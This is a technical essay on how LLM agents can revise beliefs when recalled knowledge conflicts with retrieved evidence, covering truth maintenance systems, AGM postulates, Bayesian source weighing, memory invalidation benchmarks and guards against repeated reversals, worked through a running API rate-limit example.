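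Doyle answered that a theory of how people think and a design for a useful program have different aims. People might well prefer a program that reasons differently from them if it performs better. Recording reasons also doesn't force a program to act on them every time. A developer can encode Harman's principle by making each belief an assumption with "this belief has been directly challenged" on its out-list.

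Doyle disputed the claim that tracking reasons takes more computation than ranking beliefs by entrenchment. If no reason depends on the absence of a belief, the time needed to update a TMS grows at most with the cube of the number of beliefs. With out-lists, which list beliefs that must be absent, it can grow exponentially, but so can the time needed for revision by entrenchment, even if the ranking never changes. If a ranking did capture everything the reasons contain, keeping it up to date would take about as much work as maintaining the reasons.

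Gärdenfors hoped that ranking beliefs by how reluctantly an agent would give them up could capture the reasons for them. For example, an agent that believes it is raining and that Oscar is wearing his hat may learn that the rain belief is unfounded, and must then decide whether to drop the hat belief too. The ranking can settle this by placing "rain or hat" above or below "rain or no hat", so in a sense it encodes whether rain was the reason. But the definition of a reason that Gärdenfors considered fails when a belief has two independent reasons, because the belief survives the removal of either one and so neither counts as a reason. An agent looking for alternative support needs a definition that handles this case.

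Another difficulty for the coherence side is a postulate of AGM contraction called Recovery. It requires an agent that removes a belief and later adds it back to regain everything it lost. In the standard counterexample, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then discovers that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. The reader later learns from a reliable source that she had a child. Recovery would restore the beliefs in both the son and the daughter, although the only evidence for them was the novel.

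Harman's description fits a language model's recall well, since recall comes with no record of its source. A strict foundations rule would leave the agent unable to use anything it learned in training, so it is sensible to treat recall as an assumption of Doyle's kind, which holds until something challenges it. But the harness already has the address of retrieved evidence and the time it was fetched, so storing them adds almost no overhead. Gärdenfors's assumption that reasons rarely fail also suits software poorly, because keys expire and providers change their limits.

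### What models do without a rule

*Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng, Pan and Amiri, 2025) compares the answers that models, now old, gave from their own knowledge with those they gave using tools. GPT-4o's two answers conflicted on 14.1% of questions, and those of one 8-billion-parameter model conflicted on 83.2%. (The paper gives an average of 49.8%, but the seven rates it reports average 39.9%.) When GPT-4o's answers conflicted, the tool was right 51% of the time, recall 19%, and neither 30%, so a rule that only chooses between the two would have been wrong in at least 30% of these conflicts.

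The models then tried to settle the conflicts themselves. By the paper's definitions, GPT-4o kept its wrong recall 41.9% of the time when the tool was right, and followed a wrong tool 41.7% of the time when its recall was right. At those rates, it would get about 41% of the conflicts right, compared with 51% if it always trusted the tool. But always trusting the tool would have worked badly for Qwen 2.5 72B, whose recall was right in 43% of its conflicts and whose tools were right in 31%. A fixed preference for either source needs testing with the model and tools it will be applied to.

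Which source newer models follow depends heavily on how the conflict reaches them. Earlier studies disagreed about whether models keep to what they learned in training or defer to what they read. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that those studies examined different situations. In one, the model simply sees a document; in another, it has already committed to an answer; in the third, the task specifies which source to use. To compare these situations, Jeripity Venkata gave five models questions about subjects such as films and authors, each with a sentence that stated a false answer. The table shows the percentage of cases in which a model adopted the false answer. The first three columns of figures cover up to 450 questions, and the last covers a sample of 100.

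| Model | Sentence alone | After committing, obscure facts | After committing, well-known facts | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |

The instruction mattered most. When instructed to use only the document, all five models adopted the false answer every time. A developer who instructs a model to "answer only from the documents" has therefore adopted the Success postulate, probably unintentionally.

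If an agent states the limit it recalls before opening the documentation, the harness can record that answer unaffected by the page, but the agent may then be less willing to accept what the page says. That reluctance helped in this study because every sentence shown to the models was false. It would cause errors when the page is correct. The harness can avoid this problem by asking for the recalled limit in a separate call. Quoting a previous answer back in a single message had much less effect on Claude and GPT-5.5, which still followed the false sentence 94.2% and 98.2% of the time, respectively.

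The models were more likely to keep recalled facts about popular subjects, which presumably appeared more often in their training data. *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes models as keeping recall they are confident in and deferring to context on less familiar matters. This is reasonable for stable facts but bad for software, because the old limit of a popular service may appear thousands of times in the training data. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) examines a similar problem in code generation, where a library function changes after training ends.

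Explicitly comparing recall with retrieved evidence helps with some conflicts. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash state the answer the document implied, state its own answer, compare them, isolate the premise that caused any conflict, and then decide. Accuracy on 2,250 questions with misleading documents rose from 63.0% to 78.1%. A plain instruction to override the document where it contradicted established facts achieved most of that gain, reaching 73.5%. The five steps raised accuracy from 58.4% to 88.0% when the misleading document had swapped one name for another. When it had shifted something in time, the change from 68.8% to 71.3% was within the margin of error. The rate-limit conflict is about time, so the agent probably needs the dates of its sources more than a better procedure for reasoning about them.

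*AGM-Bench* tests models against the AGM postulates using 2,400 synthetic scenarios. Seven models nearly always accepted the new claim and stayed consistent, but they changed more beliefs than necessary, including unrelated ones. Over several revisions, they kept some claims they should have retracted and retracted others that the new evidence did not affect. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 handled single revisions better than ordinary chat models but got worse faster as revisions accumulated. Because the benchmark's Success score rewards models for accepting the new claim, a high score is not necessarily good when an agent must decide whether to trust retrieved evidence.

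### Repetition and order

Two pages that give the same figure may both have copied it from a third. Models seem to account for this poorly. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) gave four models documents that opposed their initial answer to a yes-or-no question. The documents were either distinct or paraphrases of a single one.

| Model | Changed its answer: distinct documents | Changed its answer: paraphrases of one |
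|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

With only one or two documents, Llama needed distinct evidence to change its answer, but repetition became the main influence as the number of documents grew. This effect weakened for Llama when the context already contained a document on each side, though it persisted in some of the smaller models. The documents had no source or date, so the models could judge them only by their text, but paraphrases of one text are not hard to recognise.

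Document order mattered less, with Llama 3.5 percentage points more likely to keep its initial answer when the document supporting it came first. This is the opposite of yielding to the latest message, which suggests that documents in a single prompt and messages over several turns can produce different biases. Asking the model which document swayed it would not reveal the problem, because Llama named the correct document, the one whose removal would change its answer most, on only 26% of questions.

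### Weighing the pages with Bayes' rule

Probabilities offer a way to count a copied source once. In Bayes' rule, learning s changes the probability of any claim x to p(s & x) / p(s). The rule gives s itself a probability of 1, and no later use of the rule can lower it, so s should be "the page gives 60" and never "the limit is 60". For two rival claims the rule is easier to apply as odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

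The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this page if the first claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the second is true.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the standard limit must be 60 or 100, that the model recalls 100, and that 70% of the API limits it recalled in past tasks were current. The odds of 60 against 100 then start at 3 to 7. A developer would have to measure that 70%, because general scores are a poor guide. Without any document, Jeripity Venkata's models correctly answered between 39.6% and 62.0% of questions that were unrelated to APIs.

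The documentation page would give 60 with probability 0.95 if the limit is 60 and 0.05 if it is 100, so it favours 60 by a factor of 19. The cached page, whose age the agent doesn't know, would give 100 with probability 0.8 if the limit is 100 and 0.2 if it is 60, so it favours 100 by a factor of 4. The agent then finds a blog post that also gives 100 and would be as reliable as the cached page if it were independent.

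| Evidence so far | Odds of 60 to 100 | Probability of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of 100 | 3 : 7 | 30% |
| Documentation page gives 60 | 57 : 7 | 89% |
| Cached page gives 100 | 57 : 28 | 67% |
| Blog post gives 100, independently | 57 : 112 | 34% |
| Blog post gives 100, copied from the cached page | 57 : 28 | 67% |

Whether the agent should reverse depends entirely on whether the blog post is a copy. If it is, it would give 100 whatever the limit is today, so it adds nothing. If the agent is unsure and gives copying a probability c, the blog post's ratio in favour of 100 is

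(c + 0.8(1 − c)) / (c + 0.2(1 − c)).

This falls from 4 when c is 0 to 1 when c is 1. Once c exceeds 0.275, 60 remains the likelier figure. So a moderate suspicion that the post is a copy, based perhaps on identical wording, is enough for the agent to keep 60, even without proof.

The same reasoning applies to recall. If the model learned 100 from an earlier copy of the cached page, the page adds no independent evidence for 100, and the probability that 60 is correct stays near 89%. An ATMS can record the overlap as a shared assumption about the original source.

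### A decision table

The probabilities become a policy once the developer sets thresholds. The table below uses 85% and 15%, which are also only illustrative.

| Situation | Decision | What the agent records | Rate-limit case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new claim is at least 85% likely | Accept | The old claim as rejected, with the reason | The documentation's 60, after the recall (89%) |
| The new claim is at most 15% likely, or its source adds nothing new | Reject | The new claim, its source and the reason for rejecting it | The blog post, if it copies the cached page |
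| The claim falls in between, and a check could settle it | Check again | Both claims as assumptions, and the query to run | The undated cached page: look for its date |
| The claim falls in between, and no useful check is available in time | Mark unresolved | Both claims and the conflict, with no conclusion about the limit | No date to find: send 60 requests, which either figure allows |

An agent that checks again should consult new evidence, because rereading an unchanged page has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and so barely changes the odds. The check should also be able to find a third answer, since neither the recalled nor the retrieved answer was right in 30% of GPT-4o's conflicts, and the odds compare only those two.

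An agent can sometimes act sensibly while the belief is unresolved. On a standard account, splitting the batch is the better choice when the probability of 60 exceeds b / (a + b), where a is the harm from 30 refused requests and b is the harm from missing the deadline. If the refusals would do three times as much harm as missing the deadline, the threshold is 25%, and splitting is the better choice in every row of the Bayesian table.

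Applying a threshold to each belief separately can let through a conclusion that is too uncertain to act on. After reading the documentation, the agent is 89% sure that the limit is 60. If it is also 90% sure that its account is standard, both beliefs pass the 85% threshold, and a JTMS would mark them IN, along with "the batch does not fit". But if the two beliefs are independent, the chance that both are true is only 80%. The agent should apply its threshold to the conclusion it is about to act on. Here, 80% is below the threshold, so the agent would check the account.

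## Withdrawing what no longer has support

After the rate-limit agent rejects the recalled figure of 100, it still has to deal with everything it based on that figure. Suppose it had calculated that a nightly sync of 3,000 requests takes 30 minutes and told the user so on Monday, judged that a standard account would be enough for next month's traffic, and queued the batch of 90 for noon. Searching its notes for "100" might not turn up any of these, so the agent needs the recorded links to find them.

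### The procedure

The harness can carry out the withdrawal in five steps:

1. Mark the dropped belief as rejected, and store the reason and the date.
2. Follow the links forward to everything that depends on the belief, directly or through other beliefs.
3. Suspend any pending action among the dependents.
4. Check each dependent for alternative support, ignoring any reason that leads back to the dropped belief.
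5. Mark each dependent, then release, change or cancel the suspended actions.

Suspending comes before checking because a check may take several model calls, and the batch could go out in the meantime. The restriction in step 4 prevents circular support, as clearing the labels does in a JTMS.

A JTMS would mark every unsupported belief OUT, but an agent needs to treat some of these beliefs differently from others. Four marks cover most cases:

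| Mark | When it applies | How the agent may use the belief | Rate-limit example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Another recorded reason still holds | As before | A batch of 50 fits, since a limit of 60 also allows it |
| Uncertain | The support has gone, but nothing shows that the belief is false | Only after a check | A standard account is enough for next month |
| To be recomputed | The belief came from a calculation whose input has changed | Only after rerunning the calculation | The sync takes 30 minutes (at 60 a minute, it takes 50) |
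| Historical | The belief correctly records something in the past | To answer questions about the past | On Monday the agent told the user 30 minutes |

The belief that "a batch of 50 fits" stays current only if the model has recorded the reason based on 60. Otherwise the belief is uncertain until the model works it out again. The agent can put off recomputing the sync time until a task needs it, but it splits the queued batch immediately. It can't take back Monday's message, but it can send the user a correction.

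### Why marking is safer than deleting

An agent that deletes or overwrites an outdated belief can lose the ability to answer questions about the past. *PACMI* tested this with 100 cases, each containing six saved memories, one piece of new evidence and three questions: one about the present, one about the past, and one that took an outdated fact for granted. A system that rewrote old memories in place answered 42% of the questions about the past correctly. Every system that kept the old text scored at least 95%.

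Deletion also causes trouble when the withdrawal was a mistake. If the documentation page turns out to describe a different product, an agent that had deleted the limit of 100 and everything based on it would have to rebuild all of it. It would also have no record of rejecting 100, so the next page to give that figure would look like new evidence.

*Is Agent Memory a Database?* (Orogat, 2026) describes the memory product Mem0 as overwriting or deleting a fact when a new one conflicts with it, which destroys the chain of evidence. Zep, another memory product, keeps the old fact and records when it stopped being valid, but it handles one link at a time and does not re-examine facts that depended on the old one. The paper proposes storing every value a fact has had, with its time and source, and evaluating the connected facts whenever one changes.

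A developer also has to distinguish between code and the evidence that it works. *EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) considers a coding agent that has to keep a program consistent with an outside reference. The program reads a base rate of 0.10 and a VIP rate of 0.80 from the same table. An updated reference keeps the base rate but omits the VIP rate. The claim about the base rate is unaffected. The claim about the VIP rate becomes "unprovable" because there is no new value to check it against, but the program keeps using 0.80. Deleting the rate would break working code merely because the agent could no longer verify it.

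If the harness keeps old text, the model may still read it as current. For questions about the present, *PACMI* adjusts each memory's search score according to its mark, from +0.12 for an active memory to −0.22 for a superseded one. Even so, about a third of the entries it retrieved for these questions were outdated or depended on something outdated. A harness should probably leave such entries out of current work altogether unless the model needs to see why the agent rejected them.

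### Whether agents notice outdated memories

Marks would matter less if models reliably detected outdated memories on their own. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they do, using 400 scenarios in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In each scenario, a later remark undermines an earlier memory without explicitly cancelling it. For example, a user says they cycle to work every day, and months later mentions a broken leg.

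Each scenario comes with three questions. The first is whether the old belief still holds. The second takes that belief for granted, such as a request for a maintenance plan for the bicycle the user rides every day. The third depends on the change without mentioning it, such as a request for a commuting plan for the week. In some scenarios, the new remark concerns the same fact as the old memory, as when someone who lived in Seattle sets up utilities in Portland. In others, like the broken leg, it concerns a different fact that the old one depends on. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the two types, in that order.

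| System | Direct question | False premise | Acting on the change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognised a change when asked about it, but accepted the false premise of most questions that assumed the old state. Poor retrieval doesn't explain such failures. LightMem, a memory system that Chao and colleagues examined closely, retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the direct and false-premise questions. When it did, it still failed 56.1% of the direct questions and 99.0% of those with a false premise. LightMem could often have resolved the conflict earlier, when the new evidence came in. It recalled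 the old entry alongside the new evidence in 60.5% of cases, but marked only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update.

CUPMem, which Chao and colleagues built in response, makes that decision when the evidence arrives. It collects old entries about the same subject and any others the change could affect, and a model decides whether to keep each one, retire it, replace it or mark the current state as unknown. Only active entries can then serve as current facts. CUPMem made GPT-4o-mini far better at rejecting false premises, but the model still acted on the change less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro did with the plain history. Blocking the belief that the user cycles to work doesn't ensure that the model will take the broken leg into account when it plans a commute.

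Some of the benchmark's expected answers are debatable. In one scenario, a user says they live in Portland and later finds that dry heat has driven a bark scorpion indoors and into their boot. The benchmark treats the belief that they live in Portland as invalid, but the user could be travelling, so "uncertain" seems a better mark than "false".

### How much propagation adds

*PACMI* passes marks along links according to the type of link. When new evidence replaces a memory, that memory is marked superseded. Any claim it supports then needs verification, and any decision that used such a claim becomes historical. If two paths reach the same memory, it gets the mark further from "active". The procedure has no step for alternative support, so a claim with a second, independent source would still lose its active status. The test cases could not expose this, because they all have the same two-link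 chain, and every memory along it really is affected.

The full system made three errors on the 300 questions, against 29 for the best competing system. The whole difference came from the 100 questions with a false premise, and was mostly due to a component that checks each question for outdated assumptions. Without that component, errors on those questions rose from three to 50. Removing propagation raised total errors from three to 11, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.057).

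That result does not settle how useful propagation is. Each search returned up to five of only seven stored entries, and the results included the new evidence 98.7% of the time, so the model could often work out the consequences without any marks. An agent with thousands of memories would seldom have all the relevant ones in its context. The benchmark also supplied the dependency links, which an agent in real use would have to find itself.

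### The Grounded Continuation verifier

*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check a model's next statement before anyone relies on it. A language model called the Interpreter turns each message in a conversation into one or more of eight operations, such as observing, hypothesising, supporting or revising. An ordinary program uses these operations to maintain a map of claims and what each one rests on. To check a new statement, the program finds the matching record in the map and traces its supports back. The statement passes only if every record the program reaches is still accepted.

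Under this rule, extra evidence makes a claim easier to overturn. Suppose the documentation page gives a limit of 60 and the provider later confirms it by email. The map adds the email to the claim's list of supports, and the claim then fails the check if the agent discards either source. A JTMS would keep the claim as long as one source remained. To get the same effect here, the Interpreter has to enter "the limit is 60" a second time, as a separate record supported by the email. Even then, a conclusion linked only to the first record would fail if the agent discarded the documentation page.

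This at least errs on the side of caution. When a premise no longer holds, the program lists every claim with a path back to it but doesn't change any marks, so a developer can treat the list as claims to re-examine. In one of the researchers' examples, a team chooses a library for shared editing, partly because nobody has confirmed plans for long-running documents. When the plans are confirmed, the query returns only that decision. It leaves out the team's earlier judgment that building its own system would be too risky, because that judgment depended on a six-week deadline.

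The main test used streams of 455 to 18,332 numbered facts, in which later facts replaced 35% to 40% of the earlier ones. Across five models, accuracy on questions about a single fact rose from 0.46–0.95 with ordinary retrieval to 0.94–0.98 with the verifier. On questions that required a chain of facts, it rose from 0.04–0.13 to 0.64–0.74.

Hiding the replaced facts produced most of the gain on single-fact questions. When He and colleagues ran the ordinary retriever on only the facts still in force, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.980, slightly above its 0.970 with the full method. On chained questions, it scored 0.228 with the ordinary retriever and 0.715 with the full method, which follows links from the people and things named in the question. Those links connect facts that mention the same thing rather than connecting conclusions to the reasons for them, so the test is better evidence for marking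 outdated facts than for withdrawing what depended on them.

The results also depend on how accurately the map is filled in. In the main test, hand-written templates parsed the facts. When GPT-4o read the raw text of the two shorter streams instead, accuracy stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the template results for all three models tested, but the sentences in those streams were short and regular. In a scripted conversation between three engineers tracing a fault, Claude Sonnet 4 was the best of four Interpreters. It identified exactly the right operations in 63% of messages, but only 30% of the time on the four turns where a claim's status or the group's awareness changed. Newer models would probably do better. On long open-ended conversations, with GPT-4o filling in the map, the verifier raised the average score from 0.202 to 0.249 on questions whose evidence had later changed, and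 made no significant difference on the rest.

Finding the dependents is easy when the links are correct. On 64 cases drawn from investigation files, a program that followed the links all the way found exactly the right set each time, while stopping after one link did so in only 13. GPT-4o was also right on all 64 when given just the relevant chain, and on 61 when given an entire file of about 51,000 tokens. The program's main advantage here is that it takes under a microsecond and doesn't call a model.

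### Dependence is not falsity

A belief can lose its support and still be true. If the provider raises the limit from 60 to 80, "the batch of 90 does not fit" loses one of its premises, but 90 requests still exceed the limit. Anand (2026), in *Impact Is Not Invalidation*, measured how often something similar happens in software, where running the code shows whether a claim is true.

Each claim was a test that passed before a change to a Python library. Many projects run their tests automatically and reject any change that leaves one failing, so a developer who changes the code's behavior has to update the affected tests at the same time. Anand therefore ran the old version of each test on the new code and counted the claim as false if the test failed. The main comparison used 604 claims from 17 libraries that had not been used to design the prompts. Of these claims, 151 had become false.

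One method was pytest-testmon, a tool that records which lines of code each test runs and selects the tests a change could affect. The others were language models that read the change and answered a question. In the table, precision is the share of flagged claims that were false, and recall is the share of false claims that the method flagged. The recall figures for Claude Opus 5 are estimates based on how often it flagged a claim.

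| Method | Question | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| pytest-testmon | Could the change affect this test? | 0.415 | 0.868 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Does the change preserve behaviour? | 0.291 | 0.689 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Does this claim still hold? | 0.794 | 0.715 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Does the change preserve behaviour? | 0.309 | about 0.89 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Does this claim still hold? | 0.974 | about 0.74 |

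Testmon flagged 131 of the 151 false claims, along with 185 that were still true. The 20 false claims it missed were all among the fifth of claims for which it had no usable record. So even where its dependency information was essentially complete, most of the claims it flagged were still true.

Asking about behaviour did little better than flagging every claim, which would give a precision of 0.25. In one case, a change removed an argument check from the function nth_combination. A model would be correct to report a change in behaviour, but the stored claim was about a different function, all_equal, which the change did not touch. Showing the models the claim while still asking about behaviour raised precision by only 0.01 to 0.02. Asking about the claim itself raised it by a further 0.49 for Gemini and 0.65 for Opus.

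Testmon records that a test ran some code, which is a looser connection than relying on a particular value in that code. We therefore can't infer from Testmon's precision how well a good record of justifications would perform. Finer links reduce false alarms considerably. In the test projects that Hsu and colleagues generated, tracking dependencies by file marked about 88 of 96 program behaviours as doubtful when a change had affected only about 17.

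Hsu and colleagues also found that the wording of the task affected scores. Agents at first had to report behaviours affected by a change in "something they depend on", which many agents took to mean any change in a file the behaviour used. When the instructions specified the values and logic each behaviour actually used, the median score of agents with fine-grained records rose from 0.67 to 1.00, with the same model, tools and records. Under the clearer instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 did better with these records than with prose notes in all seven projects. Claude Sonnet 5 scored perfectly with them, and often without them.

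False claims are much rarer in practice than in Anand's comparison, where a quarter of the claims were false. Only 1.8% of the claims in the full collection had become false. At that rate, precision would fall to 0.037 for testmon, 0.174 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and roughly two-thirds for Opus 5, though the Opus 5 estimate rests on about three false alarms. A flag from a cheap model should therefore mark a claim as uncertain, and a stronger model or a test should decide whether it is false. Memories written as ordinary sentences are also somewhat harder to judge. Rewriting the claims as prose lowered Gemini's precision from 0.794 to 0.711.

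### Nominating claims and then checking them

These results suggest a two-step procedure, in which the dependency links identify which claims to review and a model then checks each one. Suppose the provider publishes a list of changes to its API. The links identify everything the agent took from the old documentation, including the limit of 60, the login method and the error codes. The harness then prompts the model about each claim separately, for instance with "Given these changes, is the standard limit still 60?" A single question about whether the API has changed would cast doubt on every claim. The model should also be able to answer that it can't tell, as with the missing VIP rate.

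Nobody has tested this combination on Anand's claims, but the published counts let us estimate a range for its performance. If testmon selected the claims for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to check, the model would examine only 52% of them. Together, the two steps would catch between 58% and 72% of the false claims, compared with 72% if the model checked every claim. Using the links would save model calls and might remove some false alarms, but it could also miss more outdated claims. If an action is hard to undo, the agent should therefore verify the claims behind it directly, even when the model has cleared them.

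The check can't help with a claim that the links don't flag, and StateGraph's search missed more than a third of the true links. *TRACE* doesn't rely on stored links for this step. When an agent rejoins a team after an absence, a broad scan looks for events that might have undermined its saved memories, and a verifier then judges each pair of event and memory. On the STALE scenarios where one fact undermines a different one, *TRACE* scored 52.3% with Qwen3.5-122B, against 30.0% for the best of the five methods it was compared with. With Gemini 3 Flash, it scored 88.8% against 70.3%. Removing the scan and verifier lowered the Qwen version's score by 25.8 points. *TRACE* did not consistently improve results on another benchmark, where updates explicitly replaced old information.

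This accuracy takes more tokens. In a smaller comparison with Qwen, *TRACE* used about 2.3 times as many tokens as the simpler methods. CUPMem was even more accurate than *TRACE*, at 80.6% against 58.9%, but used four times as many tokens. An agent with a limited number of tokens can check the claims behind its suspended actions first and leave the others marked uncertain until a task needs them. The rate-limit agent would check the limit before noon, and could wait to check next month's traffic until somebody has to choose an account.

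## Stopping repeated reversals and testing the result

An agent may return to a conclusion a few turns after withdrawing it. A short argument shows that a truth maintenance system prevents this if certain premises hold, but a language model can break every one of them, so the harness needs extra guards. Nobody seems to have published a controlled trial that counts an agent's reversals with and without a truth maintenance system, though several studies test parts of the idea.

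### The termination argument

Let Rₜ be the evidence in the record after turn t, and suppose the agent's conclusion is cₜ = f(Rₜ) for a fixed function f. If the next turn adds nothing to the record, then Rₜ₊₁ = Rₜ and the conclusion stays the same, so k new items can change the conclusion at most k times.

In the rate-limit example, the record gains three items: the recalled 100, the documentation's 60 and the cached page's 100. The agent bases its initial conclusion on the recalled figure, and the other two items can each cause one reversal. Reopening the documentation page adds nothing to the record if the page hasn't changed, so the agent can't reverse a third time.

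This limits the number of reversals but doesn't make the final conclusion right. For example, an agent that answers "fits" to everything it reads never reverses, even if its conclusion is wrong. The limit also depends on k being finite, but an agent with a search tool can always fetch another page.

A JTMS doesn't quite meet the premise, because its labels can depend on the order in which evidence arrived. But it relabels only after the record changes, so the bound still holds as long as the relabelling finishes. *Toward a Compositional Knowledge Architecture for a Shared Organizational Cortex* (2026) describes a justification-based system in which a new justification can only add support. The program checks each supporting link for cycles before adding it, and relabelling visits each claim at most once. Out-lists remove that guarantee because they make odd loops possible. The system also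 processes changes in batches, initially every five minutes, so a page that switched from 60 to 100 and back within one batch might cause no reversal.

The premises can fail in six ways:

| Failure | Rate-limit example | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| The model rewords a rejected claim and enters it as new | "Standard accounts get 100 calls a minute" | Match new claims against rejected ones, and require a new reason for any reversal |
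| Extraction varies between readings | A second reading of the same page takes the enterprise limit for the standard one | Extract once for each version of a page |
| The program breaks ties at random | Two equally ranked pages give 60 and 100 | Use a fixed rule for ties |
| No stable labelling exists | A limit of 60 discredits the page that supports it | Mark every claim in the loop unresolved |
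| The source alternates | Two servers return 60 and 100 in turn | Mark the limit unresolved and cap the search |
| The model ignores the record | The record supports 60, but the model plans for 100 | Have the harness check each action against the record |

### Restated claims and repeated extraction

A truth maintenance system treats a reworded claim as a new entry, so k has no limit if the model can create entries by rephrasing old ones.

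Keeping evidence separate from claims helps stop repeated reversals. *BoardroomAI* (2026), a system in which several agents deliberate over a decision, accepts evidence only if it has a source address, a retrieval time and a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the content. Repeating a model-generated claim never turns it into evidence. A reworded claim therefore has the same evidence as the original, and the reason for rejecting the original still applies.

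The harness still has to recognise the restatement, and comparing text is unreliable. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) scored answers by checking whether they contained the expected words. The check rejected "goalie" when the expected answer was "goaltender", and accepted the outdated answer "rugby union" when the expected answer was "rugby". For a rate limit, the harness can instead compare fields such as account type, value, unit and date. If the harness misses a match, it allows a reversal it should have stopped. A false match may do more harm, because the harness then discards new evidence as old, for example by treating "100 since last week" as a repeat of "100 in 2024".

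Once the harness recognises a restatement, it can prompt the agent for a new reason. The reason should not have been in the record when the agent rejected the claim, and it should bear on why the agent rejected it. For the rejected limit of 100, a cached page dated later than the documentation would qualify, but an undated one would not.

Old material often comes back in at least one kind of agent. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which language models repeatedly modify programs and a test selects the versions to build on. Over 121 runs, about 30% of the lines the models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same run. Some of these returns may be harmless because the searches develop many versions at once, but an exact comparison also misses any line that came back in a different form.

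Variation in extraction has a similar effect to rewording. *Keep Your Receipts* (2026) points out that, for knowledge graphs built by agents, the classical withdrawal algorithms need a justification record that only a deterministic program can write, and that rerunning a language model can't recover one. The paper instead has the model state what each entry is based on when it creates the entry. Withdrawing a source from a graph of 24,381 entries then took 1 to 21 milliseconds, with no model calls.

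The rate-limit harness can likewise read each version of a page once and store the result under the page's hash. Any mistake in that reading then persists until somebody checks it. *Keep Your Receipts* includes such a check, which deletes the evidence cited for an entry and tests whether the model still produces the entry from what is left.

### Ties and conflicts that nothing settles

Ties are common when an agent has only a few pieces of evidence. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes TANGLE, a set of 541 cases in which an agent's saved memories about a user conflict and nothing available settles the matter. In one of the three kinds of case, which has 193 examples, the right answer depends on context that the question leaves out. A majority vote of the memories in these examples produced a tie 28.0% of the time and a margin of at most one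 vote 71.5% of the time. A fixed rule for ties, such as keeping the current conclusion, stops the agent from switching at random, but it gives no reason to think the conclusion is right, so the agent should also mark the question as unresolved.

The hardest TANGLE cases are the 121 in which a user's behaviour keeps changing, for example by repeatedly adopting and abandoning a sleep schedule. Two judge models scored the responses of five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their average scores on these cases were 10.8 and 10.1 out of 20, compared with roughly 15 where context was missing and 12 where sources disagreed. The models recounted the history accurately, scoring about 3.5 out of 4 for faithfulness to the memories, but they scored at most 1.03 for matching their confidence to the evidence and 0.69 for asking a useful question. A model could describe every change of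 habit and then recommend a plan that assumed the latest habit would last.

An "unresolved" mark is therefore useful only if it changes what the agent does. Rules that pick the newest memory, the majority or the highest-ranked source always give the agent a value to commit to. Yang and colleagues had models choose an action before writing a reply: commit to an answer, give a conditional one, ask the user, verify, defer the decision, or try something reversible. Claude Sonnet 5's confidence then matched the evidence better, with the largest gains on changing behaviour and conflicting sources. Gemini 3.1 Pro also improved on confidence but covered less of the relevant evidence, so its overall score hardly changed. The rate-limit agent could similarly send 60 requests and check the account before sending the rest.

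The memory system also has to keep both sides of a conflict, because the agent can't mark a conflict if its memory has kept only the cached page's 100. Among four systems the study tested, Letta preserved the whole conflict in 91.7% of cases, Mem0 in 69.1%, A-mem in 47.0% and MemOS in 46.2%.

A source that alternates between values doesn't invalidate the termination argument, because each result is new, but k rises with every fetch. If the documentation page has returned 60, then 100, then 60 again, the harness should record the page as unstable and stop treating further fetches of it as reasons to reverse. The limit then stays unresolved until a different source settles it or the search budget runs out.

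### When the model ignores the record

A model may ignore an accurate record, as Qwen3-8B sometimes did with its earlier tool calls. Poikarayil and colleagues gave two small models four numbered statements at a time and told them that higher numbers replace lower ones. When the four were the current fact and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. The researchers then replaced one unrelated statement with an outdated version of the fact. Qwen2.5-7B got only 33 questions right and Qwen3-14B got 65, and in every new error the model gave the outdated value.

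Some of the "current" facts were false in the real world, such as Thomas Kyd being the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, so the models' recall may have favoured the old version. Their recall may also favour the old limit of a popular service.

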